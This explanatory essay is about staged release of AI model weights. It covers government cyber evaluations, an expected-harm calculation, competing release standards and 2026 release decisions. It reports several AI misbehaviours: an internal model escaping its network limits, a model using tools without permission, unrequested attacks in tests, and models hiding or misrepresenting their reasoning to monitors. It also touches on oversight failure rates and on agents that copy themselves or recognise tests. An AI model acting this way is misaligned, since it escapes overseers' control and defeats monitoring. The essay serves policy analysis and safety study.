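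Government institutes tested some of the leading open models of 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two institutes tested how far models could get in exploiting 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models but better than GLM-5.2, and could not complete the hardest stages.

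Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with these attacks, so an attacker would gain little by removing them. An ordinary test of Kimi K3's hacking ability therefore comes closer to the worst case than an ordinary test of gpt-oss's biology ability did, because gpt-oss refused questions it could have answered. The test still does not show how much better Kimi K3 could become if someone trained it specifically for hacking.

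According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners evaluated the model under controlled conditions before the company gave more people access through its own servers. Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave it a chance to find problems while it could still withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues call tests after hostile fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release", but they do not say whether Z.AI or its partners ran any on GLM-5.3.

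## What would count as adequate control before opening a closed system

In a staged release like Z.AI's, the developer gives up some control at each step. Several groups have proposed rules for when to allow the next step, and the release decisions of 2026 show how much those rules help.

### From internal use to published weights

A developer's own staff use a new model first. The developer may then give access to selected partners, offer the model to the public through a website or a programming interface (API), and finally publish the weights. Until that last step, the model runs only on computers the developer controls.

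OpenAI has opened different models to different degrees. In 2019 it published a small version of GPT-2, an early model that could write coherent paragraphs, and released the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. It offered the more capable GPT-3 only through an API, so that it could change access if harmful uses appeared. In a comment to an American government agency, OpenAI (2024) said this kind of control had allowed it and Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the hackers had run those models on their own hardware, OpenAI would have had no way to stop them.

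| Step | Filters | Monitoring | Withdrawal | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Work if switched on | Can cover every use | Complete | Reaches every copy |
| Selected partners | Work, but the developer may loosen them for a partner | Can cover every use, by known users | Complete | Reaches every copy |
| Public interface | Work, though some users get past them | Can cover every use, but users may hide who they are | Complete, except for what users have already learned or copied | Reaches every copy |
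| Published weights | Anyone can remove them | None | Impossible | Reaches only users who install it |

The first row assumes that the model stays where the developer put it. In September 2026 an internal research model at OpenAI got past the limits on its network access, and OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). Thieves could also steal the weights of a model meant only for internal use and publish them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer cannot shut down systems that others build with leaked weights.

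A public interface can also let other developers copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Withdrawing the original model would not affect those copies. According to the Russian report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries less about the lost business than about copies that have the original's dangerous abilities but not its safeguards.

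Developers can also let a few approved users download the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) calls this a gated download. The developer checks who wants the weights and why, keeps a record, and marks each copy with a unique fingerprint where it can. A fingerprint might identify who leaked a copy, but it would not undo the leak. Licence terms offer even less protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models in breach of the licence.

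### The cost of a step that nobody can undo

A developer can publish the weights of a closed model at any time, but can never close an open one. An invented example shows what this difference may be worth. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model would add $0.1 billion of harm a year, and a 10% chance that it would add $20 billion a year. If the bad case lasts *T* years before someone stops it, the expected harm over five years is

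0.9 × $0.1 billion × 5 + 0.1 × $20 billion × *T* = $0.45 billion + $2 billion × *T*.

If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw the model in the bad case, so *T* is 5 and the expected harm is $10.45 billion. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and withdraws it after six months in the bad case, *T* is 0.5 and the expected harm is $1.45 billion. The $9 billion difference comes entirely from the bad case, which probably won't happen. If money is the only concern, publishing is worthwhile only if it brings at least $9 billion more in benefits over the five years than access through the developer's servers would.

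The developer could also offer the model through an interface for six months and then publish the weights if nothing bad has come to light. If six months are always enough to reveal the bad case, the expected harm is still $1.45 billion, and the public waits only half a year for the weights. If they reveal it only half the time, the expected harm is

$0.45 billion + 0.1 × (0.5 × $10 billion + 0.5 × $100 billion) = $5.95 billion.

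A trial period could easily miss dangerous misuse, because the filters that protect the public during the trial also prevent the developer from seeing what people would do without them.

Competition reduces the benefit of holding the weights back. Suppose another developer will publish an equally dangerous model after one year. Harm after that date would happen anyway, so the first developer's model adds only one year of harm: $2.09 billion with published weights, or $1.09 billion with access it can withdraw. Holding the weights back therefore prevents $1 billion of harm instead of $9 billion. Even if the first developer withdrew its model, society would still expect $9.45 billion of harm over the five years, mostly from the second developer's weights. A single cautious company can therefore achieve little unless others follow the same rule.

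### Four proposed standards

All four main proposals reject a simple choice between open and closed. Seger and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, recommended that developers first state what they hope to gain from openness and then look for a less risky way to get it. Researchers who want to study a model may need only an API that lets them look inside it. A company building a product may need only a plug-in, which the developer or an outside auditor can check before release. If a system designs medicines but could also design poisons, a supervised group could run it and make the medicines available to everyone.

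These alternatives let the developer decide who gets access. Seger and colleagues worry that companies would favour friendly researchers, or control what outsiders can study by choosing which permissions to grant. They suggest that an independent body could allocate access instead. They also say that a model too dangerous to publish today may become safe to publish once society has better defences.

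Barrett and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, come closest to a rule for when to open a closed system. They recommend that a developer release a model at or near the frontier in closed form before publishing its weights. The developer should publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over "a sufficient time period" and it has enough confidence in its risk management. The most capable models should get the longest and deepest evaluation.

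The rule puts the reversible steps first, which the example above supports, but it sets no minimum length for the closed stage. A few months of closed use can reveal common failures, such as filters that users regularly defeat, but by the 3/*n* bound it cannot establish that the risk of catastrophe is low. The closed stage also shows only how the model behaves with its safeguards in place, so it cannot replace tests of a version without them.

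Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, with more open tiers for models that developers have shown to be safer. Most models could remain open. If a model exceeds a danger threshold but would be valuable to science, its developer could let approved researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. Other users could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe enough for any open tier.

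The proposal leaves the thresholds to government AI safety institutes and other specialists, which is reasonable for a policy proposal but means a developer cannot yet use the tiers to decide whether to open a particular model. It also illustrates why developers need a common threshold. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that did better on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the same dangers as Anthropic's tests, so R1 was not necessarily more dangerous, but the two companies reached opposite decisions without anyone having compared the risks.

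The most recent standard, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, has three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even from versions of the model that others have modified to be harmful, and the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should use staged or restricted access, and in the red zone it should suspend the release. Tse and colleagues argue that the green zone should end at a lower level of ability for an open model than for a closed one, because more people can misuse an open model and nobody can monitor them.

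The developer places a model in a zone by weighing what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will use it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues want an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each of these, so two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones. They also say the right zone depends on the resilience of the society that receives the model, but published weights reach every country at once. A developer that judged resilience by a country with fast software repairs and good hospitals would underestimate the harm in less resilient countries.

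The standards also disagree about which models a developer should use for comparison. Tse and colleagues scale the checks to how close a model comes to the best closed models, and allow lighter checks well below that level. Barrett and colleagues say that a developer planning to publish weights may need to compare its model with other open ones. GLM-5.3, for example, led other open models in hacking but trailed the best closed ones by several months. A developer that considered this gap large could justify lighter checks under the first approach, but the second would require the most thorough checks because the model is ahead of other open models. The second approach is safer for deciding whether to publish weights, because attackers can already download the weaker models and would gain most from a stronger one.

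### The case for openness

Keeping weights closed has drawbacks that a risk estimate leaves out. Outside researchers can look for hidden flaws in an open model without asking the developer's permission. Hospitals can run it without sending patients' records to another company, and security teams can adapt it to defend their own networks. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, counts more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's and 160,000 of Alibaba's.

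The commentary warns of "digital feudalism" if everyone has to rent the best AI from a handful of firms. It argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they cannot reduce at lower cost. Filters in the model are only one defence. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders, and software companies can fix flaws. Laws that hold developers responsible for every later use would mainly deter open developers, who cannot see or control those uses.

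How far precaution would keep open models behind closed ones depends on the rule. If every model had to spend six months behind an interface before publication, open models would always be at least six months old, but they would keep improving. If the rule instead banned publishing weights above a fixed level of ability, the gap would grow with every new closed model. The worry about permanent dependence on a few firms is therefore a much stronger objection to a fixed ban than to a delay. Regular reviews of the limit would help, provided the limit could rise as defences improved.

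AI Frontiers also argues that governments should not restrict models on the basis of estimates in which they have little confidence. This is a good reason to be sceptical of exact probabilities, but it does not justify waiting until a severe harm is likely. In the five-year example above, the $20 billion case has only a 10% chance, so a government that waited until it was more likely than not would allow publication and accept an expected harm of $10.45 billion. The commentary's claim that the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage has become hard to defend for hacking, because OpenAI has since judged that Astra meets its Critical threshold and AI agents have broken into real companies.

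Openness may also distribute power less widely than its supporters hope. Seger and colleagues point out that few groups can afford the computing power to develop a frontier model, even if they can download one. The original developer can also add outsiders' improvements to its own products. The security record of open-source software does not fully carry over to AI models either. Programmers can often repair a flaw in ordinary software quickly, but researchers may not know how to remove one from an AI model, and nobody can make users install the corrected version.

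Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, told the Harvard Gazette that a search of Hugging Face finds about 15,000 open models that people have modified to stop them refusing requests. There are hundreds of thousands of other modified versions, so most people who modify open models probably do it for ordinary purposes, but any number of attackers can use a single dangerous version.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* supports openness and proposes that American developers publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes independent risk evaluations. In return, the government would protect developers from antitrust cases when they cooperate on security. The institute concedes that only a narrow range of models may be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. A fixed schedule would also put pressure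 on evaluators, since each failed model would mean a missed release. Even so, the proposal would make outside evaluation a condition of release. AI Frontiers is also willing to accept this requirement, which is the least controversial part of the standards.

### How the standards fit the decisions of 2026

One system can be at two steps at once. OpenAI has opened Astra to the public for most purposes, but only selected users can use its most advanced hacking skills, which are the most dangerous. This fits the advice of Seger and colleagues and of Özcan and colleagues, and OpenAI can still change the limits. None of the standards specifies what share of forbidden requests a model must refuse, so we can't use them to determine whether the limits are strong enough.

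Astra's release also shows why outsiders should test a model. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra never attacked the surrounding infrastructure, while GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to. The Next Web reports that in AISI's simulated tests, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests differed, so both results may be correct, but OpenAI's results alone would have suggested that Astra was the safer model in this respect. AISI did not report its figures until more than three weeks after the release began.

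OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case for standards that focus on criminals. OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and persist when it met obstacles. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), it tried to use a tool or service without proper permission during a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

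Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They do cover flaws that spread to every product built on an open model, which would include an agent's tendency to exceed its permissions. Because GPT-6.1 Astra was still in internal use, OpenAI could keep it from the public and use the underlying model for further training. If OpenAI had published the weights before finding the fault, every copy would have kept the fault until its user chose to replace the model.

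Jain's statement gives no figure for the threshold, so an outsider cannot check whether the model missed it or an earlier model met it. The decision was cautious, but it provides little guidance for the next decision.

Anthropic also delayed the wide release of Mythos, planned for February 2026, by four months while it built stronger safeguards, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак*. Such a delay gives defenders only a little time. In October, Casper expected an open model to match the hacking skills of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas.

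Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 followed the order that Barrett and colleagues recommend. However, the account of the release comes from a framework that Z.AI helped write, and it mentions no test result that would have stopped the release. An outside evaluator would need to know in advance which results would stop a release to tell whether the tests could have prevented it or only delayed it.

In late November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also postponed the early training of its next model from November to January. Anthropic now has to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future models. Two weeks is long enough for many automated tests, but in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the participants' work alone took eight weeks.

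Under the waiting period, internal use counts as a form of opening, though most of the release standards barely discuss internal use. According to unwire.hk, relaying Axios, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt they can make some unreleased models safe enough for the public. The two companies are discussing whether to keep their most capable models internal or allow only certain uses. Some of these models reportedly leave out parts of their reasoning, or give a convincing explanation that does not match it, which weakens monitoring at every step. An Anthropic spokesperson said keeping a model inside the company does not guarantee safety either.

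### Would the atmosphere catch fire?

Physicists once had to decide whether to run an experiment that might, in theory, destroy the world. In 1942 Edward Teller, who was working on the American atomic bomb, asked whether a bomb's explosion could set off a chain of nuclear reactions in the air. If the heat made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy they released might make nearby nuclei fuse too. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, calculated that this would not happen. The first test took place in New Mexico in July 1945.

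Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report in 1946. They compared the rate at which fusion would heat the air, *G*, with the rate at which the hot air would lose energy as radiation, *L*. The reaction can sustain itself only if

*G*(*T*) > *L*(*T*)

at some temperature *T*. They found that the losses were larger at every temperature they considered, although they had assumed a high rate for a reaction that nobody had measured well. They still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

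The famous probability has a weaker basis, a 1959 interview by the novelist Pearl Buck with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. According to her article, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. The Los Alamos report contains no such figure, and Bethe later insisted that ignition was impossible and had never been a question of probability. The Guardian retold the story in May 2025 with odds of one in three million, about nine times lower.

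That article reported a proposal by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI safety. He wanted AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of an extremely powerful AI system. His own estimate was about 90%. He argued that companies should have to produce a figure instead of saying they felt confident, and that if several companies' figures agreed, this would help governments cooperate on safety.

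Requiring a number would make companies state their assumptions, but it would not give them anything like the equations for *G* and *L*. Physicists could calculate how hot nitrogen radiates because they had tested the underlying theory in many other settings. To make a comparable calculation for AI, researchers would need a measurable process with a known limit.

One candidate is the ability of people or weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in four games in which one side tries to deceive or defeat the other, and fitted curves relating success to general ability. It then estimated how often supervision would succeed against a system 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rank players. The estimates were about 52% for a debating game and between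 9% and 14% for the other three. These results are a starting point for a calculation, but the right figure depends heavily on which game most resembles real supervision. The curves are also fitted to existing models, and no established theory guarantees that they will hold for future ones.

A balance similar to the one for nitrogen might work for agents that copy themselves between computers. Let *r* be the average number of new copies that each copy makes before defenders delete it. The outbreak dies out if *r* stays below 1, but if *r* is above 1, the number of copies can grow until the agents run out of suitable computers. Researchers could measure *r* in a sealed network with active defenders. Unlike nitrogen, however, an agent may improve its methods, or recognise the test and behave differently. A measured value of 0.5 would therefore be useful evidence about one agent on one network,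 but not a general limit.

Epidemics follow the same arithmetic, and health authorities know much more about them. If vaccines, isolation and treatment can keep each case from infecting more than one other person on average, an outbreak will stay limited however much AI helped its makers. But health authorities would have to guess how fast a new disease spreads.

In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would react. An AI developer with a convincing calculation of one route to disaster would likewise still need to consider what it leaves out.

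### Conditions that present methods can check

The four standards overlap on six conditions, although some of their authors spell out only part of the list.

| Condition before publishing weights | Can present methods check it? |
|---|---|
| The developer has tested the most dangerous version that others could make from the model. | Partly. Hostile fine-tuning shows what a skilled team achieved, and a richer or more inventive group may achieve more. |
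| The remaining safeguards survive modification. | Attackers can show that a safeguard fails, but nobody can yet show that one will last. |
| Outsiders have evaluated the model and could have objected before release. | Yes, if the developer publishes who they were, what access they had and when they reported. |
| The developer has widened access in stages without serious harm. | Yes for common failures. A quiet stage cannot establish a low risk of catastrophe. |
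| Society can withstand the harm that remains. | Partly. Testers can check whether companies have repaired known flaws or whether DNA suppliers refuse dangerous orders. |
| The benefits outweigh the remaining risk. | No, except where even a very rough estimate is far from the limit. |

A regulator could make the third and fourth conditions compulsory now, and could require the tests described in the first, because a developer either takes these steps or does not. The second condition can already stop a release, because a developer has failed to show that publication is safe if the model has a dangerous ability and a cheap attack removes its safeguards. Even if a developer met the first five conditions, the sixth would still require judgement, because no existing test can reliably distinguish a 10% chance of the bad case from a 20% chance. In the five-year example, that difference would raise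 the expected harm of publication from $10.45 billion to $20.4 billion.
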